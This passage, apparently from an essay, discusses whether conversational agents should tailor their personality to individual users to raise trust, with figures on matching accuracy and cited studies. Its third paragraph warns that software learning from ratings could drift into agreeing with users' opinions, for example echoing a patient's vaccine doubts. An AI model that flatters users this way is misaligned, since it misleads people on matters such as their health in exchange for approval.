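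Even then, the software has to identify those users correctly. Suppose half of all users trust the warm agent 0.2 points more and the other half trust the serious one 0.2 points more. If everyone gets the same agent, 50% get the wrong one. To match users with agents, a company would have to build a psychological profile of every user. If its software then sorted 60% of them correctly, 40% would still get the wrong agent, and average trust would rise by only 0.02 points (0.10 × 0.2).

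Some of the adaptation that Li and colleagues propose needs no personality profile. They suggest that an agent could calm an impulsive user before continuing, or encourage a humble one to describe their talents. An agent can do both by responding to what the person has just written. Oh and colleagues asked each user about their current worry and built a character around it, which increased rapport without any estimate of the user's personality.

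A system designed to maximise trust could also come to resemble its users in a harmful way, by agreeing with their opinions. Such agreement raised trust far more reliably than matching users' personality, so software that learns from ratings could drift towards telling people what they already believe. A patient who distrusts vaccines might then get an agent that repeats those doubts, and rate it highly.

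Letting people choose is a simpler way to allow for their differences. It suits a health or companion agent that someone will use for months, but it suits a job interview less well. If Albert does get applicants to take more risks with the hiring manager, either all the applicants for a job should meet him or none should.
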